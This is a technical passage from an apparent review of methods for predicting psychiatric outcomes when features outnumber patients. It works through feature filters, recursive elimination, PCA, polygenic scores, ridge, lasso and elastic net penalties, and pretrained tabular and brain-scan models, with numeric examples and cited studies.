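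Signals in psychiatry also seem to be weak. If scores are normally distributed, explaining half of the variance in a yes-or-no outcome with equal groups corresponds to classifying about 84% of people correctly. The best balanced accuracy in the Berlin study, 66%, corresponds to about 15% of the variance. The true figure may be higher, because perfect weights would do better than weights estimated from 102 patients. But with independent features, it would have to be several times higher before a model that fits the training data exactly could beat predicting the average. Low noise is less critical under the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues, but those conditions only guarantee an accuracy close to that of the best linear model, which may itself be poor.

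Small samples weaken even that guarantee. With 80 patients, the guarantee is useful only if the direction of greatest variance in the features holds far more than 1/80 of the total variance. If that direction held a tenth, Bartlett and colleagues' bound would still include an error term proportional to √(10/80), or 0.35, which is too large to guarantee much when the signal is weak. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that whether overfitting is benign can differ greatly between normally distributed and other data, depending on which measure of weight size the model minimises. Symptom ratings and counts of genetic variants are not normally distributed.

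Fitting the training data exactly also has little benefit. For independent features of equal variance, Hastie and colleagues found that ridge regression with a well-tuned penalty, which keeps the weights small but fits the data imperfectly, outperforms the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of p to n. In their hidden-factor case, the best penalty shrinks to zero when p is very large, so an exact fit can at most match ridge regression.

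The autism study offers a rough practical test, because its cross-validation could have kept all 19,900 connections. With about 139 people in each training set, a linear classifier using every connection could have fit any set of labels perfectly. If such a fit had worked best on held-out people, cross-validation should have tended to select it, but it mostly selected about 40 connections. That selection relied on small held-out groups and may have been partly luck, and a different way of fitting all the connections might have done better.

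## Reducing the number of features before fitting

Most researchers with thousands of features reduce that number before fitting a model, either by selecting some of the original features or by combining the features into a smaller number of new ones. *Machine learning for autism spectrum disorder diagnosis using structural magnetic resonance imaging*, a review, also separates supervised reduction, which uses the training subjects' outcomes, from unsupervised reduction, which uses only their features. This difference has a large effect on how well a method works in a small sample.

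### Univariate filters

A univariate filter scores each feature on its own by how strongly it is related to the outcome in the training subjects. It then keeps either every feature above a threshold or a fixed number or percentage of the highest-scoring features. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is usually a t statistic, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by its standard error. For a graded outcome, such as the change in a symptom score, it is usually a correlation. *Machine learning for neuroimaging with scikit-learn*, a guide to a popular software library, recommends a filter followed by a support vector machine as a simple and efficient way to classify brain scans.

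Suppose a study has 10,000 independent features and two groups of equal size, remitters and non-remitters. Twenty features are informative, and the groups differ on each of them by 0.5 standard deviations. The other 9,980 are noise. The researcher keeps every feature with a p-value below 0.01. By definition 1% of the noise features pass, which is about 100, however many subjects there are. For an informative feature, the t statistic averages about

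0.5 × √(n/4)

With 40 subjects, the average t statistic for an informative feature is 1.6, but a feature needs 2.7 to pass. An informative feature therefore passes only if its observed difference is larger than the true one by chance. This happens about 14% of the time, so about 3 of the 20 informative features pass. With 400 subjects, the average is 5 and the threshold is 2.6, so nearly all 20 pass. About 100 noise features pass at either sample size.

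The table adds a stricter filter and shows roughly how accurately the simple classifier from the previous section classifies new people. That classifier weights each feature by the estimated difference between the groups.

| Subjects | Filter | Noise features kept | Informative features kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | 9,980 | 20 | 53% |
| 40 | p-value below 0.01 | 100 | 3 | 53% |
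| 40 | p-value below 0.0001 | 1 | 0.1 | 51% |
| 400 | None | 9,980 | 20 | 60% |
| 400 | p-value below 0.01 | 100 | 20 | 75% |
| 400 | p-value below 0.0001 | 1 | 17 | 84% |

With 40 subjects, the filter removes 99% of the noise features, but accuracy does not change because the filter also removes most of the informative features and keeps the noise features with the largest chance differences. A feature passes only if it differs between the groups by at least 0.86 standard deviations in the sample, so every noise feature that passes appears more useful than the informative features really are. With 400 subjects, the same filter works well, and a stricter one brings accuracy close to the 87% that someone could reach by knowing the 20 informative features and their true differences.

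Overlap between real features makes selection harder still. Kerr, Douglas and colleagues (2014) point out in *The utility of data-driven feature selection*, a commentary on brain imaging, that neighbouring voxels often carry nearly the same information. If one patch of the brain differs strongly between groups, voxels from that patch may fill the top of the ranking, while a weaker feature that carries different information is left out. In *Disease Prediction based on Functional Connectomes*, Watanabe, Kessler and colleagues (2013) object that the usual selection methods don't use the relative positions of brain connections.

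A filter can also discard a feature that helps only in combination with others. Kerr and colleagues give the example of features that control for a nuisance such as age. Suppose an illness shrinks the hippocampus by 0.5 standard deviations, age accounts for half of the variation in hippocampal volume within each group, and the groups have the same average age. Age then has a t statistic near zero, so the filter drops it. But a model with both features could correct the volume for age, raising the group difference to 0.71 standard deviations and accuracy from 60% to 64%. A filter can miss interactions for the same reason. If a blood marker predicts remission in women and non-remission in men equally strongly, it shows no overall difference in a sample with equal numbers of women and men.

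### Recursive feature elimination

Wrapper methods choose features by training the classifier on different subsets and comparing the results. Trying every subset is impractical, since even 100 features form more than 75 million subsets of five. Recursive feature elimination (RFE) is a common shortcut. The researcher trains a classifier, usually a linear support vector machine, on all the features, discards those with the smallest weights, and retrains on the rest, repeating this until a chosen number remain.

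According to Kassraian-Fard and colleagues, wrappers have the advantage of accounting for how features depend on one another, since each weight comes from a model that contains the other features. The drawback is computing time. Cutting the study's 19,900 brain connections to 40 one at a time would take 19,860 rounds of training, and nested cross-validation would multiply that by about a hundred. Discarding half of the remaining features in each round takes only nine rounds. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues recommend using a filter first, then a wrapper on the features that are left. This saves time, but a feature that the filter wrongly discards never reaches the wrapper.

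Kerr and colleagues argue that recursive feature elimination (RFE) has much the same faults as a t-test filter, because it still judges each feature by its individual weight. A feature that corrects for age would get a larger weight than noise but a smaller one than the features that mark the illness, so RFE tends to remove it early if the researcher stops at a preset number of features. Stopping when accuracy begins to fall might keep it in the model. They also note that RFE amounts to taking an ordinary support vector machine and setting its smallest weights to exactly zero. That can be expected to help only if the best model is sparse, meaning that most features have no use.

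When features outnumber subjects, the early rounds of feature elimination are the least reliable, because they remove the most features based on weights that partly reflect chance. A support vector machine also divides weight among near-identical features. Ten copies of a useful feature would each get about a tenth of the weight, so one large cut could remove all ten.

### Principal component analysis

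Principal component analysis (PCA) combines features instead of selecting them. It takes the table of features, without the outcomes, and returns a few new features called components. Each is a weighted sum of all the original ones. After subtracting each feature's average, the researcher finds the weights v that give

the largest variance of Xv, with v₁² + v₂² + … + vₚ² = 1

In principal component analysis, each component is a weighted sum of the features, with weights whose squares sum to one. The first component has the largest possible variance, and each later one has the largest variance among the sums that are uncorrelated with all earlier components. The same weights are used to calculate a new patient's value on each component.

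Principal component analysis of n subjects produces at most n − 1 components, because once each feature's average is subtracted, the n rows of the table add up to zero and the last row follows from the others. The 30,628 connections from 80 patients in the Berlin OCD study would therefore yield at most 79 components. Keeping all 79 would not prevent overfitting, since 79 weights and a constant can fit 80 outcomes exactly. Researchers therefore keep only the first few components, often as many as they need to cover a set share of the total variance.

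Keeping only the principal components with the most variance is risky because a component with a lot of variance may be unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the volumes of two brain regions correlate at 0.8, mainly because people with larger heads have larger regions, and the illness appears only as one region being small compared with the other. If both volumes are rescaled to have the same variance, the first component is their sum, with 90% of the variance, and the second is their difference, with 10%. A researcher who keeps enough components to cover 90% of the variance keeps head size and discards the difference, which is the only component that could predict the illness.

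The features also have to share enough variance for PCA to find a pattern. If all other directions have a variance of 1, in large samples PCA can recover a direction only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(p/n). For 80 people (n) and 30,628 features (p), this threshold is about 21. Brain connections share so much variance that their strongest patterns probably exceed it. If researchers combine several kinds of data, the kind with the most features tends to dominate. In the EMBARC depression trial, four out of five features came from the EEG, so the EEG would supply four fifths of the variance after every feature was rescaled to the same variance.

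Opinions on principal component analysis (PCA) differ. *Clinical Application of Machine Learning Models for Brain Imaging in Epilepsy* describes it as a way to shrink the input that does not improve accuracy. Kerr and colleagues are more optimistic about PCA and the related independent component analysis, because both can merge overlapping voxels into one regional feature. They cite several imaging studies in which merging voxels substantially improved predictions for new people. Two of those studies estimated age from brain scans, which is a favourable case because ageing changes much of the brain at once, which produces a lot of shared variance, whereas most psychiatric disorders have subtler effects.

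Components can also be hard to interpret, as Kassraian-Fard and colleagues warn, because each one mixes all the features. Those from independent component analysis are easier to interpret. In functional scans, they often correspond to known networks such as the default mode network, a set of regions that are active together at rest.

### Summaries fixed in advance

Researchers can also decide how to combine features before they see any of the study's data, often by using a brain atlas. According to *Structural neuroimaging as clinical predictor*, one widely used program measures the thickness of the cortex at more than 160,000 points, and averaging over an atlas cuts this to a few hundred numbers. The reduction is much larger for connectivity, where each feature is a pair of locations. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues averaged about 50,000 voxels per person into 200 regions, which cut the number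 of pairs from 1.25 billion to 19,900.

Averaging the points in a region works well if they behave alike, but if the region is too large, it can dilute a local effect. Suppose a region has 100 points, all correlated with each other at 0.5, and an illness thins ten of them by 0.5 standard deviations. The average over the whole region then differs between patients and controls by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.67 for the average over the ten affected points. To avoid mixing unlike voxels, Kassraian-Fard and colleagues used an atlas whose regions had more uniform activity than those of standard anatomical atlases.

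Using fewer features is not always better. *Comparing and Scaling fMRI Features for Brain-Behavior Prediction* (2025) compared nine kinds of features from functional brain scans. Functional connectivity predicted cognition, age and sex best, although it usually has far more features than measures with one number per region.

Like a brain atlas, a symptom scale combines many measurements into fewer features. The total score on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale replaces 30 items with one number, and random errors in the ratings partly cancel out. But the total loses information about the pattern of items. If hostility predicts a good response to a drug and emotional withdrawal predicts an equally poor one, the two effects cancel in the total. Subscale scores are a compromise, with a few more features and less cancellation.

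Researchers compute a composite inflammation score by rescaling several blood markers, such as interleukin-6 and C-reactive protein, and averaging them. If each of five markers correlates at 0.5 with a person's underlying level of inflammation, and their errors are independent, the average correlates with it at 0.79. But the errors may not be independent, because a cold or obesity can raise several markers at once, and averaging does not remove errors they share. Researchers who use the score also assume that the markers reflect one process. If only one of the five is related to the outcome, averaging it with the other four dilutes its signal.

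Prior knowledge can guide which features to select as well as how to combine them. Iniesta and colleagues describe a study by Perlis, who chose 15 features that were easy to obtain and used them to predict resistance to antidepressants. A web tool for clinicians was then based on that model, and it would have been harder to use with thousands of features.

### Why it is safer to ignore the outcome in small samples

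PCA and fixed summaries such as regional averages don't use the outcomes, so shuffling the outcomes among the subjects would not change the reduced features. A filter or RFE would select different features, and these would seem to predict the shuffled outcomes.

With 50 subjects and an outcome unrelated to every feature, ten features fixed in advance would together explain about 20% of the variation in the training outcomes by chance (10/49). The best single feature out of 10,000 would explain about 27% on its own, and the best ten together would explain far more. Selecting those ten therefore already fits the model to a lot of noise, even though it has only ten weights to estimate.

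A reduction that ignores the outcome may discard the signal, and recruiting more subjects won't bring it back. Filters, by contrast, improve as the sample grows, as the example with 40 and 400 subjects shows. Fixed summaries are therefore easier to justify in small studies than in large ones.

A summary is fixed only if the researcher chose it without looking at the results. Someone who tries five atlases and keeps the one that predicts best has used the outcome to select features. Any such choice has to be made inside each training set.

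### Comparisons on brain scans

In *Does feature selection improve classification accuracy?*, Chu, Hsu and colleagues (2012) compared feature selection methods on brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, with about 300,000 voxels per person. They trained support vector machines on all the voxels, on voxels selected by a t-test filter or by recursive feature elimination (RFE), on a region chosen from prior knowledge, and on filtered voxels within that region. Neither the filter nor RFE did better than using every voxel. The most accurate results came from using prior knowledge that the disease damages the hippocampus.

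Kerr and colleagues accept these findings but think they have little bearing on other selection methods. They re-examined an analysis of 164 people in which Chu and colleagues had varied the penalty of the support vector machine. At the best penalty, the results for the filter and RFE were within the 95% confidence interval for all voxels. At moderate and strong penalties, selection gave higher accuracy. It also made accuracy less sensitive to the choice of penalty, which matters because many researchers set the penalty in advance without tuning it.

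With 164 people, the 95% interval around a typical accuracy extends six or seven percentage points either side, so a modest gain or loss from selection could have gone unnoticed. The filter and RFE also kept at least 4,500 voxels, enough for a classifier to fit the training labels perfectly.

Prior knowledge is also unusually useful in Alzheimer's disease, because the disease has a large and well-established effect on the hippocampus. No psychiatric disorder has a brain region that marks it so clearly. In the Berlin OCD study, neither atlas regions nor whole-network summaries predicted remission better than chance.

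The autism study by Kassraian-Fard and colleagues (n = 154, p = 19,900) allows a small comparison between filtering features before fitting and using the lasso, a penalty that selects features during fitting by setting some weights to zero. Logistic regression was 58% accurate both after a filter and with the lasso applied to all 19,900 connections. The interval around each figure is about eight points either way, so this is weak evidence that the two approaches are equally good.

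### Polygenic scores

A polygenic score does use outcomes to choose its weights, but they are the outcomes of other people. It takes a person's genetic variants, often a million or more, and returns one number:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here x is the person's number of copies of a variant, β is its weight, and m is the number of variants. The weights come from a genome-wide association study, which compares how common each variant is in people with and without a disorder. Because neighbouring variants carry overlapping information, an older method keeps one variant from each overlapping group and drops those with high p-values. This is a univariate filter, but it is run on hundreds of thousands of people, and filters work well in samples that large. Newer methods keep most of the variants and shrink their weights. A clinical study that uses the finished score estimates only one extra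 weight.

The largest study of depression so far is *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025), by a working group of the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium. It covered 688,808 people with depression and 4,364,225 without. To test the polygenic score on new people, the researchers left out each of 42 European-ancestry cohorts in turn and recalculated the weights before testing the score on that cohort. Geneticists assume everyone has some underlying tendency to develop a disorder, called liability. The score explained 5.8% of the variance in liability to depression and had an AUC of 0.625. People in the top tenth of scores had about five times the odds of depression of those in the bottom tenth.

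Larger outside studies have improved the score. *Estimating disorder probability based on polygenic prediction using the BPC approach* (Uffelmann, Price and colleagues, 2025) reported an AUC of 0.572 for depression, using weights from a 2018 study with about 51,000 cases. But further improvement is limited. The consortium estimates that common variants together account for 8.4% of the variance in liability to depression, so even perfect weights for all of them would give an AUC of about 0.65.

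Scores for schizophrenia are stronger. Uffelmann and colleagues found an AUC of 0.741 in 42,670 patients and as many controls. This is still far from enough for a diagnosis, because schizophrenia affects about 1% of people and, at this AUC, only 3% or 4% of those in the top tenth of scores would have it. In a Korean sample, *Associations of polygenic risk score, environmental factors, and their interactions* reports a similar AUC of 0.724, which rose to 0.832 when the researchers added a score for environmental risks.

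A score is less accurate in people whose ancestry differs from that of the outside study's participants. In the depression study, the European weights explained between roughly 0% and 4.5% of liability across nine studies of other or mixed ancestries, and the score was not associated with depression in the largest African-ancestry sample. In a Chinese biobank, *Phenome-Wide Associations of Polygenic Scores for Schizophrenia and Major Depression* found that scores based on combined East Asian and European data explained 3.07% of liability to schizophrenia and 0.71% of liability to depression. According to *Biological insights into schizophrenia from ancestrally diverse populations* (2026), earlier schizophrenia findings fit African populations poorly because the studies recruited mostly European participants.

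The weights also reflect who has a disorder, but clinicians usually want to predict who will recover. *A scoping review of genetic studies of treatment-resistant schizophrenia* cites a comparison of 10,501 treatment-resistant patients with 20,325 others, in which the schizophrenia score explained about 2% of liability to resistance. *Understanding antidepressant change patterns in the UK Biobank* found that the depression score explained 0.22% of the variance in how often people changed antidepressants.

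Serretti, Souery and colleagues (2026), in *Polygenic liability for major depression, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder and treatment outcome*, pooled data from 4,007 patients in seven cohorts. Each standard deviation increase in the polygenic score for depression multiplied the odds of a good outcome by 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.99), but the association did not survive correction for multiple testing. If the estimate is accurate, it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.54, or a difference of 0.13 standard deviations between patients with good and poor outcomes. In the earlier example, a second feature had to differ by 0.19 standard deviations to improve predictions with 100 subjects, and by 0.06 with 1,000. By that measure, adding the depression score would make predictions slightly worse in a typical clinical study of 100 subjects and slightly better in a study of 1,000.

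## Regularisation with ridge, lasso and elastic net

Regularisation limits overfitting during the fitting itself. All the features can stay in the model, but the researcher adds a penalty on large weights, so the best weights are those that fit the training subjects fairly well and are also small. Cao, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing translational research in neuroscience through multi-task learning*, write the general form as

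loss(w) + λ × penalty(w)

The loss measures how badly the weights w fit the training outcomes, and λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts. If λ is zero, a model with more features than subjects can fit its training data exactly. If λ is very large, the weights shrink almost to zero and the model predicts roughly the average outcome for everyone.

### Three penalties

For a graded outcome, such as the change in a symptom score, the usual loss is half the sum of squared errors, ½‖y − Xw‖². The three common methods add different penalties to it:

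Ridge: ½‖y − Xw‖² + (λ/2) × (sum of wⱼ²)

Lasso: ½‖y − Xw‖² + λ × (sum of |wⱼ|)

Elastic net: ½‖y − Xw‖² + λ₁ × (sum of |wⱼ|) + (λ₂/2) × (sum of wⱼ²)

Ridge penalises the squares of the weights, lasso penalises their absolute values, and the elastic net does both. For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers use the loss from logistic regression and keep the same penalties.

Researchers need to rescale the features first, because the penalty on each feature depends on its units. A brain volume in cubic millimetres needs a weight only a thousandth as large as the same volume in cubic centimetres, so the penalty would barely affect it.

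The effect of each penalty is easiest to see when the features are orthonormal, meaning that they are uncorrelated and the squared values of each add up to one. Each penalty then acts on each least-squares weight separately. Ridge divides the weight by 1 + λ. Lasso moves it towards zero by λ, or sets it to exactly zero if it is within λ of zero. The elastic net takes the lasso step with λ₁ and then divides by 1 + λ₂.

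| Unpenalised weight | Ridge, λ = 1 | Lasso, λ = 0.10 | Elastic net, λ₁ = 0.10, λ₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| −0.08 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Ridge halves all three weights and drops none. Lasso removes the third feature, shrinks the second feature's weight almost to zero and keeps most of the first's. The difference comes from how the penalties change near zero. Cutting a weight from 0.01 to zero lowers the ridge penalty by only 0.00005. The same cut lowers the lasso penalty by 0.001, as much as a cut from 0.50 to 0.49 would.

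### Solving ridge when p is huge

Ridge has an exact solution:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here Xᵀ is the table of features with its rows and columns swapped, and I is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When p is larger than n, XᵀX has no inverse, so infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well. Adding λ to the diagonal of XᵀX makes it invertible, so ridge always has exactly one solution.

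The trouble is that XᵀX has p rows and p columns. For the 816,087 methylation sites in the study by Fiori and colleagues, it would contain 666 billion numbers and take up more than five terabytes. But the same weights are also given by

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

and XXᵀ has only n rows and n columns. For the study's 133 patients that is 17,689 numbers, which any laptop can handle. The two forms agree because (XᵀX + λI)Xᵀ and Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI) are both equal to XᵀXXᵀ + λXᵀ. Multiplying by the two inverses turns one formula into the other.

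The two patients from the earlier example have feature values 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1 and improved by 3 and 5 points. XXᵀ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. With λ = 1, the second formula gives the weights (0.5, 1.5, 2). The predicted improvements are 2.5 and 3.5 points, so the model no longer fits perfectly, but its squared weights sum to 6.5 instead of the 12.7 of the minimum-norm solution. As λ approaches zero, the ridge weights approach that solution.

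Each entry in XXᵀ measures how similar two subjects' features are. The second form can therefore predict a new patient's outcome from that patient's similarity to each training patient. Kernel ridge regression extends this to other measures of similarity, and researchers often use it with brain connectivity data.

Ridge also resembles principal component analysis in that it shrinks the weights on low-variance components the most. If the training subjects' squared values on a component add up to d², ridge multiplies the unpenalised weight on that component by d²/(d² + λ). In the earlier example, two brain volumes correlate at 0.8 and only the difference between them predicts the illness. In 50 people, with both volumes rescaled, d² is 90 for their sum and 10 for their difference. Ridge with λ = 10 keeps 90% of the weight on the sum and 50% of the weight on the difference, so it shrinks the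 difference more but leaves it in the model.

### Correlated features

Suppose two features are nearly identical and their combined weight should be 0.40. Lasso's penalty is the same whether one feature has the full 0.40 or each has 0.20, so small chance differences between the features in that sample determine the split. Often one feature gets all the weight and the other gets zero, and another sample of patients might reverse the choice. Ridge penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is half as large for two weights of 0.20 as for a single weight of 0.40, so it divides the weight almost equally.

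There is also always a lasso solution that uses at most n features, where n is the number of training subjects. If a solution uses more than n, their columns are linearly dependent, so their weights can be changed together without changing any training subject's prediction. At least one direction of change does not raise the sum of absolute weights, at least until some weight reaches zero and that feature drops out. Repeating this leaves at most n features, with the same fit and a penalty that is no larger.

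For the two example patients, the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights is (0, 2, 3), which uses two features for two patients. The largest model of Pope and colleagues had 87,571 connections and 49 patients, so lasso could keep at most 49 connections, even if thousands carried signal.

The elastic net relaxes both limits. Its squared penalty has the same effect on the fit as adding p imaginary subjects to the table, each with a value on one feature and an outcome of zero. The table then has n + p rows, so the model can keep more than n features. The squared penalty also pulls the weights of similar features together. If the elastic net keeps two features with weights of the same sign, and their correlation is r, then

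|w₁ − w₂| ≤ √(2(1 − r)) × ‖y‖ / λ₂

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared outcomes and the squared values of each feature add up to one. At r = 0.98 the limit is a fifth of what it is at r = 0.5, and identical features get identical weights. For brain connections, the elastic net can therefore keep a whole cluster of related connections where lasso might keep one of them more or less arbitrarily.

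### Blocks of unequal size

None of these penalties takes account of which features belong together. The group lasso does so by penalising whole blocks, such as a questionnaire, a gene panel and a brain scan:

½‖y − Xw‖² + λ × (sum over blocks of √p_g × ‖w_g‖)

Here p_g is the number of features in block g, and ‖w_g‖ is the square root of the sum of the block's squared weights. Penalising ‖w_g‖ affects a block in the same way that penalising an absolute value affects a single weight, so the features in a block usually enter or leave the model together.

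The factor √p_g stops large blocks from entering the model merely because of their size. Starting from an empty model, a block enters only if the length of X_gᵀy, the list of products between its features and the outcome, is more than λ√p_g. Suppose the questionnaire has 25 features, the gene panel 400 and the scan 10,000, all of them noise, and that a typical product has size s. The three lengths are then about 5s, 20s and 100s, so without this factor the scan would enter first. Dividing by √p_g brings all three to about s.

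The correction makes it hard for a large block with only a few useful features to enter the model. If ten features in the questionnaire had products of 5s, its corrected length would rise from s to 3.3s. Ten such features in the scan would raise its corrected length to only 1.01s, so the group lasso would probably either leave out the scan or keep all 10,000 of its features. Researchers can split the scan into smaller blocks, such as one for each brain network, or add an ordinary lasso penalty, which can also drop individual features within a block.

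### Sparse and dense signals

The best penalty depends on how the signal is spread over the features. Suppose there are 100 orthonormal features, at least as many subjects, and a standard error of 0.10 on each unpenalised weight. In the sparse case, four features have true weights of 0.50 and the other 96 have true weights of zero. In the dense case, all 100 have true weights of 0.10. The squared true weights sum to 1 in both cases. The table shows the expected sum of squared errors in the estimated weights, using the best λ for each method.

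| Signal | No penalty | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 4 weights of 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Dense: 100 weights of 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Ridge does equally well in both cases, because its error here depends only on the sum of the squared true weights. Lasso is much better when the signal is sparse, but worse when it is dense because it then sets many small but real weights to zero.

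*BrainXcan identifies brain features associated with behavioral and psychiatric traits* predicted features of brain scans from about 1.07 million genetic variants, using both ridge, which kept every variant, and an elastic net, which set most weights to zero. The researchers expected ridge to do better because genetic effects on the brain seem to be dense, meaning that very many variants affect each feature.

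A sparse model is easier to interpret. In the IMAGEN study, which Iniesta and colleagues describe, an elastic net selected predictors of adolescent alcohol misuse from brain scans, personality tests, life events and candidate genes. The model correctly predicted misuse in adolescents outside the original data set, and the predictors it kept included life experiences, personality and differences in the brain.

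Ridge is also limited when p is far larger than n, because its weights are always a weighted sum of the training subjects' rows, whatever the value of λ. With 100 subjects and 10,000 independent features, such a sum can capture only about 1% of the sum of squared true weights. Lasso can exceed this limit if the signal is sparse, and ridge can do well if the features are so correlated that the signal lies in a few directions of high variance.

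### Why the choice of λ is noisy

For orthonormal features, the best λ for ridge is the total noise variance of the unpenalised weights divided by the sum of the squared true weights. The true weights are unknown, so researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation within the training set. They try a range of values, often each ten times the last, and keep the one that gives the best predictions for the held-out people.

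That comparison is unreliable when a study has few subjects. Suppose two values of λ give classifiers that are truly 63% and 60% accurate, and that the classifiers disagree on a quarter of the patients. With 80 patients, they disagree on 20, and the worse classifier scores higher in roughly three out of ten studies. With 800 patients, this happens in about one out of 20. A researcher who compares dozens of values has many more chances to pick one that scored well by chance.

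A poor choice of λ often matters less for predictions than for the list of selected features. In the sparse example above, lasso predicts best with a threshold of 0.15, where the error is 0.17. The error rises only to 0.22 at a threshold of 0.10 and to 0.21 at 0.20. But the model includes about 30 noise features at 0.10, 13 at 0.15 and 4 at 0.20. Even at the threshold that predicts best, it includes three times as many noise features as real ones.

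The elastic net has a second setting, the split between its two penalties. According to *Variable selection in omics data*, which simulated samples as small as ten, choosing this split by cross-validation gives a different value for every data set and may overfit when there are few subjects. The study instead examined a range of splits, aiming to settle on one for all its analyses.

### Which method predicts best

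*Quantifying performance of machine learning methods for neuroimaging data* (2019) compared five regression methods on real and simulated data: the elastic net, kernel ridge regression, Gaussian process regression, multiple kernel learning and random forests, which average many decision trees. The researchers varied the number of subjects, the number of features and how strongly the features were related to the outcome. They also tested whether selecting features during fitting or averaging models trained on random resamples of the subjects helped.

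When effects were large, the elastic net, kernel ridge and Gaussian process regression all did well at most sample sizes. When effects were small, as they usually are in psychiatry, only the elastic net made accurate predictions, and only with more than 400 subjects. Random forests did moderately well with small effects at every sample size. The 400-subject threshold is specific to the effect sizes and feature sets in that comparison, and weaker effects would require more subjects.

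An earlier simulation, *Simulation Studies as Designed Experiments*, varied five properties of the data at once. The number of features affected the elastic net's performance most, followed by how correlated the features were and how many subjects there were. The effect of sample size also depended on the number of features, so a ranking of methods for one combination of n and p may not hold for another.

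Later results are less favourable to the elastic net. It was the weakest single model in the schizophrenia trials that Hieronymus and colleagues pooled, though with about 140 patients per feature there was little overfitting for a penalty to prevent. When the same researchers simulated data with 10 informative and 90 noise features, the elastic net clearly outperformed ordinary logistic regression.

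### Learning from related data

In Bayesian terms, a penalty is a prior, an assumption about the weights that does not come from the training data. Ridge gives the most probable weights if the true weights follow a normal distribution around zero, and lasso does so if they follow a distribution with a sharper peak and longer tails. Researchers with a small sample can also take their prior from larger datasets.

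Multi-task learning fits several related models together. In one version that Cao and colleagues describe, each cohort i has its own weights wᵢ, and the penalty pulls them towards the average w̄ of all the cohorts' weights:

(sum over cohorts of loss(wᵢ)) + λ × (sum over cohorts of ‖wᵢ − w̄‖²)

With λ = 0 each cohort has its own model, and with a very large λ all cohorts share one. Researchers applied this method to gene expression in brain samples from several schizophrenia cohorts, and the resulting models generalised better to unseen cohorts than conventional models did. Another version, a group lasso, groups each feature's weights across all tasks, so every task uses the same features. A third version strongly outperformed an elastic net fitted to each drug separately in predicting responses to various drugs from molecular profiles. As of 2022, however, Cao and colleagues knew of no use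 of this version in mental disorders.

Meta-matching transfers a model from large studies to a small one. Researchers train a model to predict many characteristics, such as age and cognitive scores, from the brain scans of tens of thousands of people. They then apply it to each person in the small study and use its outputs as features. *Multilayer meta-matching* combined five source data sets of 862 to 36,834 people and predicted traits in two other cohorts much better than kernel ridge regression. *Translating phenotypic prediction models from big to small anatomical MRI data* found a similarly large gain over the elastic net when predicting from structural scans. Both studies tested their methods on general cohorts, not psychiatric patients.

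Pope and colleagues tried meta-matching on their patients with first-episode psychosis. The pretrained model replaced each patient's 87,571 connections with 458 predicted scores covering 229 characteristics. A final kernel ridge model then used these scores to predict the change in symptoms and functioning. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual change over 100 random splits of the patients.

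| Change predicted | Patients | Kernel ridge on connections | Meta-matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning, 6 months | 49 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Functioning, 12 months | 49 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| Symptoms, 6 months | 45 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Symptoms, 12 months | 45 | −0.31 | 0.15 |

None of these correlations differed significantly from chance. With 45 patients, a correlation typically varies by about 0.15 by chance, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Pope and colleagues note that meta-matching helps only if the outcome is strongly related to at least one characteristic in the source data. Those data sets measured people at a single time, and perhaps none of the characteristics in them is closely related to recovery from psychosis.

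### Pretrained models for tables

TabPFN is a neural network trained on many artificial tables, each with its own rule linking features to outcomes. These tables act as its prior. A researcher gives it the training patients' features and outcomes, along with a new patient's features, and it predicts the new patient's outcome without further fitting.

TabPFN's second version was built for tables with up to 500 features. In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) trained it further on artificial tables with thousands of features, most of them noisy mixtures of a smaller set. This raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.97 when classifying breast cancer subtypes from 18,206 features. Random forests also reached 0.97, and the comparison did not include ridge or the elastic net.

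Newer models are built to handle wide tables. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports good performance on six data sets, most of them biomedical, with 102 to 322 samples and up to 22,215 features. *TabOmics* (López-García, 2026) trains a model with about a thirtieth as many parameters as TabPFN-3.5 and compares the two on 46 tasks with many features and few samples. The smaller model had an average AUC of 0.943 and did better on 32 of the tasks. Psychiatric outcomes are far harder to predict than the outcomes in these tasks, so this ranking may not hold for them.

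*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison that did include the classical penalties, ranking 21 models on 94 biomedical data sets. The elastic net, ridge and lasso had almost the same average rank (10.9, 11.2 and 11.4), while the best pretrained model averaged 8.0. Pretrained models also led on classification tasks with many features and few samples, where a version of TabPFN came first. But their advantage over the best classical model tended to shrink as the number of features per sample rose (a rank correlation of −0.40), which suggests that ridge and the elastic net remain competitive when p is far larger than n.

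The benchmark's eight domains range from health records to single-cell data but do not include psychiatry. There appear to be no tests of TabPFN on data from psychiatric patients with more features than subjects.

### Pretrained models for brain scans

Researchers have also pretrained large neural networks on brain scans, usually by hiding part of a scan and training the network to fill it in. A small study can then use the network's internal summary of each scan as its features. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (Ye, Pan and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of pretraining data from 2,585 to 63,401 recordings and tested the resulting networks on 12 tasks, including the diagnosis of autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). For the same amount of computing, adding scans helped on more tasks than enlarging the network did. The main comparison was with other pretrained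 brain models, so it doesn't show how much pretraining improves on ridge.

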